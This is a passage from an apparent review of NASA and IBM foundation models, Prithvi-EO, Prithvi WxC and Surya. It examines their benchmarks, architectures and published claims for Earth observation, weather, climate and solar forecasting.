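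Prithvi also came fourth on tasks with images from several dates, which should have been a strength. The test protocol encoded each date separately and averaged the results. This treats all models alike, but it prevents Prithvi's encoder from relating one date to another, which is the main purpose of its three-dimensional design.

Researchers at Microsoft, Taylor Geospatial and Arizona State University got a less favourable result when they ran 100 models through the same software (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026, *geo-eval-harness*). For classification, they froze each encoder and trained only one linear layer on its output. The table shows some results, averaged over four datasets, for models using all the bands they accept. The rank is each model's average position among 85 models.

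| Model | Average rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OlmoEarth (base size, version 1.3) | 3.8 | 78.4 |
| TerraMind (large) | 7.0 | 77.6 |
| Clay (large, version 1.5) | 10.6 | 76.6 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, 300M | 27.8 | 73.5 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on photographs | 51.4 | 67.9 |
| Random features, no pretraining | 55.9 | 65.5 |

Prithvi is well ahead of the ordinary photograph model here, but newer Earth models have overtaken it. A version of the vision model DINOv3 trained on satellite images reached 75.8 on the same four datasets using only red, green and blue. On a separate test of identifying tree species, random features scored 64.2 and Prithvi 60.6. The random features could use all the bands in that dataset, including radar, while Prithvi accepts only six, so the difference in inputs partly explains the result.

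The test also leaves out much of what Prithvi-EO was built for. Lehmann and colleagues used images from single dates throughout. Their main table for outlining tasks omits Prithvi, and their classification table includes only its 300-million-parameter version. Johannes Jakubik, Benedikt Blumenstiel and Daniela Szwarcman, who helped develop Prithvi, reviewed the implementation and results before publication, which makes a simple technical mistake less likely. Such mistakes are a real risk in this field. Changing how the software scales input values altered some scores by up to 37.5 points. An earlier audit of 152 papers, which Lehmann and colleagues cite, found 47 cases in which published scores for the same model, dataset and protocol differed by at least five points.

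### Against networks trained from scratch

The *geo-eval-harness* comparison does not include a full-sized network trained from scratch, so evidence on how Prithvi compares with one comes from individual applications. Soon after the release of version 1, outside researchers found that a U-Net designed for flood mapping outperformed it by 2.5% in water IoU on regions in the training data, while Prithvi did better by 8.6% on a region absent from that data. Jakubik and colleagues replied that a dedicated network can fit known regions very closely and that a foundation model's promise is in adapting to new ones, but acknowledged that performance on familiar regions needed to improve.

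The reply is reasonable, since a flood-mapping service will mostly face floods that nobody has labelled. But performance in new places also depends on how users fine-tune the model. In *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder* (2025), Prithvi-EO-1.0 reached a mean IoU of 88% to 89% on one dataset with each of five fine-tuning methods. The methods differed much more on a region held out of training, where scores ranged from 61% with LoRA to 82% with another method that adds small trainable modules. Simply freezing the encoder gave 80%.

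Other researchers report larger advantages for Prithvi. *Prithvi-Complimentary Adaptive Fusion Encoder (CAFE)* (2026) cites a land-cover study in which Prithvi reached a mean IoU of 62.4%, compared with 36.4% for a U-Net and 46.8% for a vision transformer. It also cites an 8% gain over a U-Net in mapping debris-covered glaciers. The 26-point lead over the U-Net in land cover is much larger than any in the developers' own tests, and poorly tuned baselines may explain part of it.

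Some teams now combine the two designs. U-Prithvi, a flood model described in the same paper, runs each image through both a U-Net and the Prithvi encoder, then merges the results. The U-Net captures pixel-level detail that Prithvi's patches tend to blur, and Prithvi contributes what it learned in pretraining.

*Utilizing a Geospatial Foundation Model for Coastline Delineation in Small Sandy Islands* (2025) tested both sizes of version 2 on mapping the coastlines of two islands in the Maldives. With five training images, the 300-million-parameter model scored an IoU of 0.851 and the larger one 0.798. With more images, the difference was usually marginal. The test covered only two islands, but the result gives users with limited computing power a reason to try the smaller model first.

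Both sizes of Prithvi are still awkward to use with new sensors. *Assessing the value of Geo-Foundational Models for Flood Inundation Mapping* (2025) applied Prithvi to radar images of floods by feeding the two radar channels into the inputs meant for blue and green light. Fine-tuning then has to adapt the encoder to values in those inputs that no longer measure colour.

### Smaller models for use in orbit

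Prithvi's developers were still using version 2 in 2026. They chose its 600-million-parameter model for a global flood study, *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits of satellite-based flood mapping* (2026), because it works directly with HLS data and already had a version fine-tuned for floods. They also cited its results in unfamiliar regions.

The model family now includes smaller models, a "tiny" edition and one with 100 million parameters, according to Maginative's *IBM, NASA & ESA Shrink TerraMind & Prithvi AI Models*. Researchers in South Australia made their own compact versions for satellites, whose computers have little memory and power. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes how they reduced the 300M model, which has 303 million weights, to versions with 76 million and 19 million. The smallest version takes up 73 megabytes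 instead of 1,157.

The team used distillation, in which a small "student" network is trained to imitate a large "teacher". Both networks received images with hidden patches, and the software adjusted the student to match the teacher's predictions rather than the true pixels. The small model had trouble with images from unfamiliar cameras, so the team fine-tuned it on images from the satellite that would carry it.

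In May 2026, NASA reported that the team had run a compressed version of Prithvi on Kanyini, a satellite owned by the South Australian government, and on IMAGIN-e, a computer aboard the International Space Station. NASA calls Prithvi the first geospatial foundation model in orbit. The tests covered flood and cloud detection. Andrew Du of the University of Adelaide told IBM Research that the model performed as well in space as on the ground.

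Processing images in orbit could shorten the time before a warning reaches the ground. Du hopes to follow a wildfire's movement within minutes instead of hours. A satellite that recognises clouds can also discard useless images instead of sending them down. Operators could add a new task later by uploading only a small output network, since the encoder would already be on board.

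## Weather and climate: Prithvi WxC

NASA and IBM released Prithvi WxC on 23 September 2024, between the two versions of Prithvi-EO. The model has 2.3 billion parameters, almost four times as many as the largest Prithvi-EO model. It takes in the whole planet at once and has to predict how the weather will develop, so *Prithvi WxC* (Schmude, Roy and colleagues, 2024) differs from Prithvi-EO in its training data, pretraining task and network design.

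### A reanalysis instead of images

A weather forecast needs starting values everywhere, but observations are uneven. Some countries have many weather stations, the oceans have few, and each satellite covers only part of the globe at a time. To get these values, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combines observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a short forecast from its previous run (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The result is called an analysis.

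A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this procedure to decades of observations, so that software upgrades do not show up in the record as changes in the weather. NASA's reanalysis, the Modern-Era Retrospective Analysis for Research and Applications, Version 2 (MERRA-2), covers 1980 to the present. Prithvi WxC uses MERRA-2 data at three-hour intervals, on a grid of 360 by 576 points spaced 0.5 degrees apart in latitude and 0.625 degrees in longitude.

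The model works with 160 values at each point:

- Ten variables at each of 14 heights make up 140 of them. They include wind, temperature, humidity, and the amounts of cloud, ice and liquid water. The heights run from just above the ground to about 20 km.
- The other 20 describe the surface or the whole column of air. Examples are sea-level pressure, soil wetness, leaf area and the sunlight reaching the ground.

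One moment therefore consists of 160 × 360 × 576 values, or about 33 million. The team trained the model on data from 1980 to 2019, about 117,000 such moments, and kept 2020 to 2023 for validation. They had to split the data by date because every sample covers the whole Earth, whereas Prithvi-EO's developers could use separate areas for training and validation.

A reanalysis is simpler to prepare because it has no cloudy images to discard. However, its values are estimates that come partly from a physics-based model, particularly where observations are scarce. Rainfall is a weak point because observations constrain it only indirectly. A network trained on MERRA-2 can learn the errors of NASA's weather model along with the behaviour of the atmosphere.

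### Filling gaps and forecasting together

Most AI weather models learn only to forecast. Prithvi-EO, as a masked autoencoder, learned only to fill gaps. Prithvi WxC does both in one step: it receives two moments with half of the tokens hidden and predicts the complete atmosphere at a chosen time. Leaving out the scaling of the inputs, the objective is

(X̂(t + δt) − C(t + δt)) / σ = f[ M(X(t), X(t − δτ)); C(t + δt), S, δt, δτ ]

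Here X is the state of the atmosphere, X̂ is the prediction and M is the masking. The network f also receives the usual climate C for the target time and fixed information S, such as elevation. The lead time δt is 0, 6, 12 or 24 hours, and the time δτ between the two inputs is 3, 6, 9 or 12 hours. The software picks both at random for each sample. When the lead time is zero, the model only fills in the masked data.

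Schmude and colleagues kept the masking for practical reasons. Real observations are sparse, so a model that can work from partial data might later accept them directly. Some uses, such as adding detail to a coarse map, don't involve forecasting. Masking also saves memory.

The left-hand side of the formula is a departure from the usual climate. The team calculated the usual value for a given date and hour as a weighted average of 1,220 values, taken from the 61 days around that date in each of 20 years. If the usual temperature is 28 °C, the true temperature is 31 °C and a typical departure σ is 4 °C, the network should output (31 − 28) / 4 = 0.75. The network therefore does not have to use capacity to learn that July is warmer than January.

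Some forecasting models get a similar benefit by predicting the change from the present. That would not work here because the change at a lead time of zero is always zero, leaving the model nothing to learn.

Departures in cloud water high in the atmosphere can be as small as 10⁻²⁶. Dividing by such small numbers made training unstable, so the team set a minimum of 10⁻⁷ for σ.

### Local and global attention

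Each token covers a two-by-two patch of grid points, which gives 180 × 288 = 51,840 tokens for the globe, compared with 1,024 in the largest Prithvi-EO model. Relating every token to every other would involve about 2.7 billion pairs in each block of the network.

Prithvi WxC avoids this by dividing the globe into 216 windows of 15 by 16 tokens and alternating between two kinds of block:

1. In a local block, each token exchanges information with the other 239 in its window. That makes 216 × 240², or about 12.4 million pairs.
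2. In a global block, each token exchanges information with the tokens at the same position in all the other windows. The top-left token of one window, for example, connects to the top-left token of every other. That makes 240 × 216², or about 11.2 million pairs.

A local block followed by a global one can carry information from any token to any other, with less than 1% of the computation needed to relate them all directly. Masking also alternates between the local and global levels, hiding scattered tokens in one training step and entire windows in the next.

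The encoder has 25 blocks and the decoder five. General pretraining ran for 100,000 steps on 64 Nvidia A100 processors. Schmude and colleagues then trained a second version for forecasting. They stopped hiding tokens, fixed the lead time at six hours and fed the model's predictions back into it for up to three steps. They also gave wind and temperature more weight than clouds. The forecasts and hurricane tests below use this version, and the other tests use the general one.

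### Reconstruction and short forecasts

The general model could reconstruct the atmosphere from 5% of the tokens when they were scattered over the globe, and from 25% when whole windows were missing, though it lost some fine structure. It receives the complete climatology (the long-term average conditions), so it has a reasonable starting estimate even where all the current data are hidden. With moderate masking, predicting six hours ahead was only slightly harder than filling gaps in the present.

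The team tested the model's forecasts up to five days ahead and compared them with published results for other AI models and ECMWF's physics-based system. Prithvi WxC did very well at 6 and 12 hours, especially for surface temperature. After about 66 hours it fell behind Pangu-Weather, a specialised AI forecaster from 2022.

Schmude and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose. They scored Prithvi WxC against MERRA-2, while the published scores use ECMWF data on a quarter-degree grid. MERRA-2's grid is coarser, so it contains less fine detail to predict incorrectly.

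### Hurricane tracks

The hurricane test included 75 forecasts of 23 Atlantic storms of category 3 to 5 between 2017 and 2023. The baselines were two versions of FourCastNet, an early AI forecasting model, one trained on MERRA-2 and the other on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis.

For Hurricane Ida in 2021, Prithvi WxC had an average track error of 64 km, compared with 202 km and 262 km for the two baselines. Its predicted landfall was within 5 km of the actual location. Across all the storms, its track error after five days was about 200 km smaller than FourCastNet's. The version of FourCastNet trained on ERA5 predicted wind speed and central pressure slightly better, probably because ERA5 has a finer grid.

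Part of this test suffers from data leakage, because the model had trained on some of the weather it was supposed to predict. The training data run to the end of 2019, and 25 of the 75 forecasts are for storms from 2017 to 2019, including Harvey, Irma and Dorian. Ida falls outside the training years, but the published averages combine storms from inside and outside that period. A comparison with a physics-based forecast or one of the stronger AI models would also have been more informative.

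### Downscaling

Downscaling turns a coarse map of the weather or climate into a finer one. Global climate models typically use grid cells around 100 km wide, which are too coarse to estimate the flood risk in one valley.

Schmude and colleagues tested this on temperature near the ground. They made detailed maps coarser, then trained new input and output layers around the frozen Prithvi WxC core to restore the detail. The first test used MERRA-2 at one sixth of its normal resolution, and the second used simulations of Europe's future climate at one twelfth. For Europe, they trained the model on a high-emissions scenario and tested it on a moderate one for 2096 to 2100.

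| Method | MERRA-2, RMSE | Europe, RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest value | 3.22 °C | 1.89 °C |
| Smooth interpolation | 3.08 °C | 1.47 °C |
| Prithvi WxC | 0.73 °C | 0.44 °C |

Interpolation is an easy baseline to beat because it only blends neighbouring values, whereas a trained network can learn where the mountains are. Schmude and colleagues argue that cutting the interpolation error by a factor of four is impressive because an earlier benchmark achieved a factor of two, but that benchmark made its maps only two times coarser. Interpolation gets worse as more detail is missing, which leaves more room for improvement. The most useful comparison is with a specialised network for Europe, which had an error of 0.55 °C, although its test covered a different area and period.

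A later study, *Precipitation Downscaling Using Foundation Model-Conditioned Diffusion* (Ribeiro, Guevara and colleagues, 2026), used stronger baselines. It estimated daily rainfall in the Colorado River Basin on a grid ten times finer than that of its weather data. Its main network was a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a plausible rain map. The study compared three ways of supplying the weather data: stacking them directly on the noise, passing them through a small encoder trained from scratch, and passing them through a frozen Prithvi WxC encoder with 216 million parameters.

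The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in the table compares a set of predictions with what happened, and lower is better. Distribution bias measures whether a model predicts light and heavy rain about as often as it should.

| | Direct stacking | Small encoder | Prithvi WxC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.557 |
| Distribution bias (lower is better) | 0.385 | 0.138 | 0.065 |
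| Frequency of 100–200 mm days, relative to the reference | About 0% | About 17% | Over 50% |
| Time per pass through the training data | 141 s | 324 s | 342 s |

Direct stacking gives the best CRPS but smooths out the downpours that cause floods. Prithvi WxC produces the most realistic heavy rain, though the test period has only 263 grid-point values in that range. The two encoders perform similarly on most other measures when both have 25 years of training data.

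Prithvi WxC needed 10 years of data to outperform direct stacking at reproducing the spatial texture of rain, while the small encoder needed 20. The abstract makes a stronger claim, describing Prithvi WxC's performance with five years of data as comparable. In the detailed results, cutting the data from 25 years to five worsened the CRPS by 16% for Prithvi WxC and 20% for the small encoder, a modest advantage for Prithvi WxC.

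### Gravity waves

Atmospheric gravity waves are ripples that form when air flows over mountains or rises in storms. They are unrelated to the gravitational waves of astronomy. They carry momentum upwards and affect the jet streams and the polar vortex. Many are too small for a climate model's grid to resolve, so modellers estimate their effect with simplified formulas called parameterisations.

Gupta, Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning AI Foundation Models to Develop Subgrid-Scale Parameterizations*, trained a replacement for these formulas. They froze the encoder and decoder of Prithvi WxC and added four trainable layers on each side. The model takes the wind, temperature and pressure on a coarse grid and estimates the momentum the waves carry. The target values came from four years of ERA5 data, whose finer grid captures the larger waves. They tested the model on one month,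 May 2015.

The baseline was a U-Net with 35 million parameters. Over the Drake Passage, south of Cape Horn, the correlation with ERA5 was 0.99 for Prithvi WxC and 0.84 for the U-Net. Over the tropical Pacific, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.76, respectively. Prithvi WxC also did better in the upper stratosphere, above the highest level in its pretraining data. Both models predicted zero too often where the waves were weak.

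Gupta and colleagues credit much of the gain to the 40 years of weather data used in pretraining. That is plausible, but they did not test this by training the same network from random weights. Prithvi WxC also has a different design from the U-Net, and its fine-tuning took about 208 processor-hours, compared with 110 for the U-Net. ERA5 is an imperfect reference because its own physics model generates the waves. The most important test is whether a climate model runs better with the new component, and in 2025 the team was still connecting it to one.

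### Forecasting rain from satellite data

The most thorough test of Prithvi WxC as a forecaster came in August 2026, when Simon Pfreundschuh of Colorado State University and his colleagues adapted it to predict rain up to four days ahead. To compensate for the weaknesses of MERRA-2, they trained the model on satellite rainfall estimates and added an encoder for raw satellite measurements of the current weather.

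Both changes helped. Models trained on MERRA-2 rain and on satellite rain each scored best against their own kind of data. The model trained on satellite rain was better at every lead time when both were checked against independent data from ground-based radar in the United States. Scoring the models only against MERRA-2 would have favored the less accurate one. The raw measurements helped mainly in the first 40 hours and most in the tropics.

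The team then compared forecasts for March to August 2025 with those of two existing systems. *Prithvi-Precip* reports a clear improvement over GEOS-FP, the NASA system that shares its physics model with MERRA-2. Prithvi-Precip was minimally more accurate than AIFS, ECMWF's AI forecaster, up to 18 hours ahead and matched it until about 36 hours when checked against American radar. It was slightly more accurate at 6 and 12 hours when checked against rain gauges in Brazil. AIFS was substantially more accurate at longer range, possibly because it starts from ECMWF's better analysis.

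IBM Research highlights one case from that period, the Texas floods of 4 July 2025. Prithvi-Precip predicted the location of the rain correctly two to three days ahead, earlier than AIFS, a leading AI forecasting model. This result is not typical, because AIFS is better on average at that range.

The final system uses a small version of Prithvi WxC, with 280 million parameters, because it beat the full-sized model at every lead time. The full-sized model required so much more computation that the team trained it on only four forecast steps in a row instead of six, and they suspect that longer training would close the gap.

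### Forecast skill or reuse

Specialised AI weather models have moved into daily use since 2024. The US weather agency NOAA put its AIGFS model into operation in December 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* that AIGFS produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's physics-based model. In December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

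Physics-based models still have an advantage in unprecedented weather. Lee describes a May 2026 study in which ECMWF's physics-based model consistently beat three AI forecasters on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that AI forecasters still depend on physics-based models for most of their training data and starting conditions.

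One way to judge Prithvi WxC is to compare its forecasts with those of these systems. A model that has learned how the atmosphere behaves should be able to predict it, and forecasting is a demanding test because errors grow with every step. Forecasts can also be checked against each day's weather, and Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* uses such checks to rank AI and physics-based models daily. By this standard Prithvi WxC is behind, since its advantage lasts for hours or a day or two, and the best specialised models do better after that.

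NASA and IBM designed Prithvi WxC for reuse. IBM (2024) said it could tackle "far more applications than existing weather AI models". The downscaling and gravity-wave tasks involve no forecasting, so a ranking of five-day forecasts is little guide to the model's performance on them. The published tests also show the same frozen core working with different variables, grids and regions. According to NASA's *Prithvi-weather-climate*, the gravity-wave version came out on the same day as the base model. IBM and NASA also offer a downscaling version in IBM's Granite family of commercial models.

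Both standards are reasonable for different users, but reuse is harder to demonstrate because the model has to beat a smaller network built for the task by enough to justify its size. So far, the evidence that it can is strongest where training data are limited. Other kinds of models can also be reused. Ribeiro and colleagues cite work in which models trained only to forecast were also used for downscaling.

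Adapting such a large model can also take a lot of computing resources. In *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to use fewer when adapting general weather models, which they say include Prithvi WxC and Microsoft's Aurora. Across three tasks, existing methods that train only a small share of the weights did clearly worse than full fine-tuning. The team's method, designed for weather data, matched full fine-tuning.

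Aurora is the model closest in purpose to Prithvi WxC. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), its developers trained it on a wider range of sources, including MERRA-2, ERA5, operational forecasts and climate simulations. They have also adapted it to air quality, ocean waves and hurricane tracks. Like the original Prithvi WxC, it produces a single forecast instead of a range of possible outcomes, which *GCMagicc v1* (2026) counts as a limitation. ClimaX, an older model, was trained first on climate simulations. Beucler and colleagues note that more varied data usually helped Aurora but that a poorly matched mixture could make some predictions worse. Prithvi WxC avoids that risk by using one reanalysis, but it inherits all of that dataset's weaknesses.

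Prithvi WxC can add detail to a climate model's output or represent a process that the climate model lacks, but it cannot predict on its own how the climate would respond to higher emissions. Beucler and colleagues argue that an AI model for climate projections must have influences such as greenhouse gases as explicit inputs, so that researchers can vary them. Prithvi WxC's 160 variables include water vapour but not carbon dioxide or methane, and its predictions start from the average climate of past decades.

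Other researchers have reused the design but not the weights. *Towards a Foundation Model for the Martian Atmosphere* describes a version with about 17 million parameters that covers Mars with 648 tokens. Its inputs include the amount of dust in the air.

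## The Sun: Surya

NASA and IBM released Surya, named after the Sanskrit word for the Sun, on 20 August 2025. The model has 366 million parameters and predicts the images a NASA satellite will capture an hour later. Its main practical use is forecasting space weather, the effect of solar activity on the Earth and spacecraft. Solar flares, which are sudden releases of magnetic energy, can disrupt radio and satellite navigation, and other eruptions can induce damaging currents in power grids. Surya's training data come from an archive that holds hundreds of terabytes of images but few examples of the largest flares.

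### Thirteen channels from one satellite

NASA launched the Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO) in February 2010, and it collects about 1.5 terabytes of data a day. Roy, Schmude and colleagues (2025), in *Surya*, used two of its instruments:

- The Atmospheric Imaging Assembly (AIA) photographs the Sun's atmosphere. Surya uses eight of its channels, seven in the extreme ultraviolet and one at a longer ultraviolet wavelength. Different channels bring out gas at different temperatures.
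- The Helioseismic and Magnetic Imager (HMI) measures the surface. It supplies five maps: three components of the magnetic field, the field along the line of sight, and the speed of the gas towards or away from the satellite.

Both instruments produce images of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, and a pixel at the centre of the disk covers about 430 km. AIA takes an image every 12 or 24 seconds, but the low-noise magnetic maps come only every 12 minutes, so the dataset uses 12-minute steps.

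Raw images from different years cannot be compared directly. Roy, Hegde and colleagues (2025) explain the corrections in *SuryaBench*, the companion paper on the data. AIA's sensors lose sensitivity with age, which would make the Sun appear to fade, so the software multiplies the images by published correction factors. It also adjusts for exposure times, which range from 0.05 to 2.9 seconds. Because the satellite can roll and its distance from the Sun changes over the year, the software turns solar north upwards, centres the disk and gives it the same radius in every image. It then resamples the HMI maps onto AIA's slightly coarser grid and pairs them with AIA images taken within two minutes. If any AIA channel is faulty throughout that interval, the software drops that moment from the dataset.

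The corrected archive runs from May 2010 to December 2024, but pretraining used only data from 2011 to 2019. NASA first announced 14 years of training data, then corrected the figure to nine on the day of the release. NASA and IBM's download page gives the figure as 14 years.

The developers kept days 15 to 31 of each year for testing and left out the two weeks on either side. The Sun turns once in about 27 days, which brings the same magnetic structures back into view, and *SuryaBench* recommends a gap of at least half a rotation between training and test data. They used the rest of each year for training, about 345,000 moments in total before allowing for missing data. They held back the data from 2020 onward so that others could test the model on a new solar cycle, the roughly 11-year rise and fall in the Sun's activity.

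The values also needed rescaling, because a few pixels are much brighter or more strongly magnetic than the rest. A logarithm compresses that range but stretches the weakest values, which in the magnetic maps are mostly noise. The noise in the line-of-sight map is about 15 gauss, and the strongest fields reach about 4,500 gauss. With the usual formula, log(1 + x), the noise would take up ln 16 / ln 4,501, or about a third of the scale. Roy and colleagues divide the values by 100 first, which reduces the noise's share to ln 1.15 / ln 46, or under 4%.

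### Learning by forecasting

Prithvi WxC learned to fill gaps and forecast at the same time, but Surya only forecasts. It receives two sets of 13 images taken an hour apart and predicts the set for one hour after the second. Training reduces the average squared error,

L = (1/N) Σ [X(t + 1) − f(X(t), X(t − 1))]²

where X(t) is the set of images at hour t, f is the network and N is the number of pixel values.

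The developers chose this task because many of the intended uses are forecasts. The task also requires the network to learn how the Sun rotates. A spot near the centre of the disk moves about 16 pixels in an hour, so repeating the last image puts every sharp feature in the wrong place. The equator also turns faster than the poles. The team first tried to build the rotation into the model, but according to IBM Research, the model did better when it learned the rotation from the images.

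Training the model to forecast makes it harder to adapt to some tasks. To predict a patch an hour ahead, the last layers mostly need information about that patch and its surroundings. Predicting whether a flare will occur anywhere on the Sun requires information from the whole disk. Averaging the final vectors, or taking their maximum, quickly gave reasonable flare forecasts but soon stopped improving. More elaborate ways of combining the vectors had too many weights for so few flares and overfitted the training data. The team also tried an extra token that can gather information from the entire image, and got its best results by combining such methods with LoRA.

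Squared error also favors blurry forecasts. When the position of a thin loop of gas is hard to predict, spreading out the brightness gives a lower error than drawing a sharp loop in the wrong place. This is why Surya's forecasts lose fine detail, especially in the magnetic maps, though the smoothing also removes noise from the faintest ultraviolet channels.

### Handling very large images

The two sets of input images take up 1.7 gigabytes. Surya cuts them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives a 256 by 256 grid, or 65,536 tokens. Each token combines all 13 channels at both times, so it starts as 2 × 13 × 16 × 16 = 6,656 numbers, which a learned matrix compresses to 1,280.

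Relating every token to every other would mean 4.3 billion pairs in each block of the network. Relating tokens only within small windows would take less computation but miss connections across the disk. Project scientist Andrés Muñoz-Jaramillo told NASA that on the Sun, "things happen at many different sizes and durations all at once". Surya uses two kinds of block to deal with this.

The first two blocks use spectral gating. A Fourier transform rewrites the grid of tokens as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the disk to fine ones a few tokens long. The block multiplies each wave by learned weights, which strengthen some patterns and suppress others, and then converts the waves back into a grid. This lets every token affect every other without comparing them in pairs.

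Surya then applies eight blocks of long-short attention, each of which combines short-range and long-range attention, instead of alternating between the two from block to block. For the short range, tokens exchange information within windows, as in the local blocks of Prithvi WxC. For the long range, the network condenses the image into a small set of summary vectors, each a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and every token attends to those summaries. With 100 summaries, for example, there would be 6.6 million pairs instead of 4.3 billion.

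The spectral blocks contain 46% of Surya's parameters. In a short trial, Roy and colleagues replaced them with more attention blocks, which left the error almost unchanged and increased memory use by 6%. The spectral blocks therefore seem to save memory without making the forecasts more accurate, although a longer trial might have shown a difference.

### Training on its own predictions

Surya forecasts further ahead by using its own predictions as input. It predicts hour t + 1 from two real observations, then hour t + 2 from that prediction and the later of the two observations. From the third hour on, both inputs are predictions, so small errors can build up.

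The main training stage ran for 160,000 steps on 128 Nvidia A100 processors. A second stage, called rollout tuning, fed the model's predictions back into it and averaged the error over all the hours predicted. This stage ran for 20,000 steps on two-hour forecasts, then for 4,000 steps each on three-, four- and five-hour forecasts, generally on 64 processors. Nvidia and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot, a US programme led by the National Science Foundation, supported the training.

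The table shows the average squared error in the model's rescaled units. The rotation baseline has 642 parameters and learns only how to shift the pixels.

| Forecast | 1 hour ahead | 12 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Last image, unchanged | 0.599 | 1.168 |
| Last image, rotated | 0.342 | 0.800 |
| Surya before rollout tuning | 0.201 | 0.385 |
| Surya as released | 0.202 | 0.317 |

The Sun's rotation accounts for much of the improvement at one hour, but Surya learned more than rotation. Rollout tuning cut the 12-hour error by 18% with almost no loss of accuracy at one hour, even though the model was never trained on forecasts longer than five hours.

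### SuryaBench and four tests

Surya was the first model in the series to come with its own suite of test tasks, SuryaBench. The lunar model later came with one called SomBench. SuryaBench includes the corrected images, labelled data for six tasks and scores for existing types of network. The Surya paper covers four of the six tasks. The other two are predicting where active regions will emerge and reconstructing the magnetic field above the surface.

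The table gives the better baseline for each of the four. The true skill statistic (TSS) is the share of flaring periods a model correctly predicts minus the share of quiet periods for which it gives a false alarm. A perfect model scores 1, and a model with no skill scores 0.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Surya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large flare within 24 hours | TSS | 0.358 (AlexNet) | 0.436 |
| Outlining active regions | IoU | 0.688 (U-Net) | 0.768 |
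| Solar wind speed in four days | RMSE (lower is better) | 93.8 km/s (ResNet50) | 75.9 km/s |
| Extreme-ultraviolet spectrum | Mean percentage error (lower is better) | 1.68% (AlexNet) | 1.48% |

Active regions are areas of strong magnetic field where most large flares start. In this test, a network must outline the active regions where opposite magnetic polarities meet. A program produced the 119,454 reference outlines from the line-of-sight magnetic map, which is one of Surya's inputs. It marked fields stronger than 50 gauss in each direction, removed small patches, widened the rest and kept the places where the two polarities overlapped. The test therefore measures how well a network reproduces the output of a fixed procedure. The paper compares Surya's 4.1 million trainable weights with the U-Net's 9.2 million, but Surya's are additions to a much larger pretrained network.

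The solar wind is a stream of charged particles that typically takes about four days to reach the Earth. Surya estimates its speed from images alone. Its error was lower than those of the baselines in the table, and lower than the published 89 km/s for a forecast that repeats the speed from 27 days earlier, when the same side of the Sun faced the Earth. Models that also use recent wind measurements have reached errors of 61 to 71 km/s. Roy and colleagues call that comparison unfair to Surya. That is reasonable for judging what Surya learned from images, but a forecasting centre would have the wind measurements and want to use them. The published figures also come from different test periods.

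Extreme-ultraviolet light heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which increases the drag on satellites. In this test, Surya estimates the strength of the light at 1,343 wavelengths at the time of the images, rather than forecasting it. Its average percentage error was about 1.5%, the same as that of FISM, the model in operational use. Its squared error was less than half of FISM's, which suggests that Surya makes fewer large errors, perhaps because it does better during flares. Surya needs only images from SDO, while FISM combines data from several instruments and other indicators of solar activity. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, came within 4% of Surya's squared error, so pretraining can explain little of Surya's advantage over FISM on that measure.

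None of the four tests includes a random-initialisation control, so the results do not show how much pretraining on nine years of images contributed.

### The announced 16% gain

In its announcement, NASA described visual predictions of flares two hours ahead and added that "these initial results surpass existing benchmarks by 16%". In a list of data highlights, NASA (2025) merged the two claims, crediting Surya with predicting flares two hours ahead at an accuracy 16% above the benchmark. Gizmodo also reported the merged claim.

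The 16% improvement and the two-hour images were separate results. IBM's press release, carried by AAP, reports the 16% improvement for classifying flares and describes the images as an additional ability. In Engadget's *IBM and NASA made an open-source AI model for predicting solar weather*, IBM's Juan Bernabé-Moreno links the figure to predicting whether there will be a flare in the next 24 hours.

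The metric and the baseline are harder to identify because the announcements refer to "accuracy" and to unnamed existing benchmarks or methods. The Surya paper contains no 16% figure and does not report accuracy for flares. It reports TSS, F1 and the Heidke skill score (HSS), which measures improvement over chance agreement.

| Model | TSS | HSS | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
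| AlexNet | 0.358 | 0.398 | 0.454 |
| Surya | 0.436 | 0.522 | 0.561 |
| Surya's gain over AlexNet | 22% | 31% | 24% |

All three gains are larger than 16%, so the announcement does not obviously exaggerate the published results. But the baselines are weak. ResNet50 learned almost nothing in this comparison, while *SuryaBench* reports a TSS of 0.261 for the same type of network. Roy and colleagues describe their flare models as a proof of concept that they have not optimised for operational use.

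Accuracy would be a poor measure in any case, as it is for floods, because the test counts only flares of the two strongest classes, M and X, which are rare. *JW-Flare* (2025), for example, describes a flare model based on a multimodal language model. For flares of class M5 and above, the model caught 170 of 176 cases and gave 1,653 false alarms in 18,406 quiet ones. Its accuracy was 91%, lower than the 99% it would have scored by never predicting a flare. Its TSS was 170/176 − 1,653/18,406 = 0.88, which looks excellent, but only 9% of its warnings were correct and its HSS was 0.16.

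There is much less evidence for the two-hour predictions. Of the three events the paper shows, one, the St Patrick's Day event, was in the training data. The other two, from January 2014 and January 2015, fall in the gaps between training and test periods, which Roy and colleagues consider far enough from the training data to rule out leakage. Surya's images brightened much as the real ones did, but a few successful cases cannot show how often the model misses a flare or predicts one that never comes. According to NASA's caption to one example, the model predicted how a flare would evolve "by looking at its beginning phase", which is easier than predicting a flare before it starts.

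### An outside test on the current solar cycle

Surya was trained on data from the previous solar cycle, and IBM's Johannes Schmude told Gizmodo at the release that testing on the current one was still to come. Bauer, Asensio Ramos and colleagues (2026), working in Germany, Spain and the United States, published such a test in *ARENA* in October. They fine-tuned Surya on data from 2010 to 2016 and tested it on data from January 2020 to April 2023, a period not included in its pretraining.

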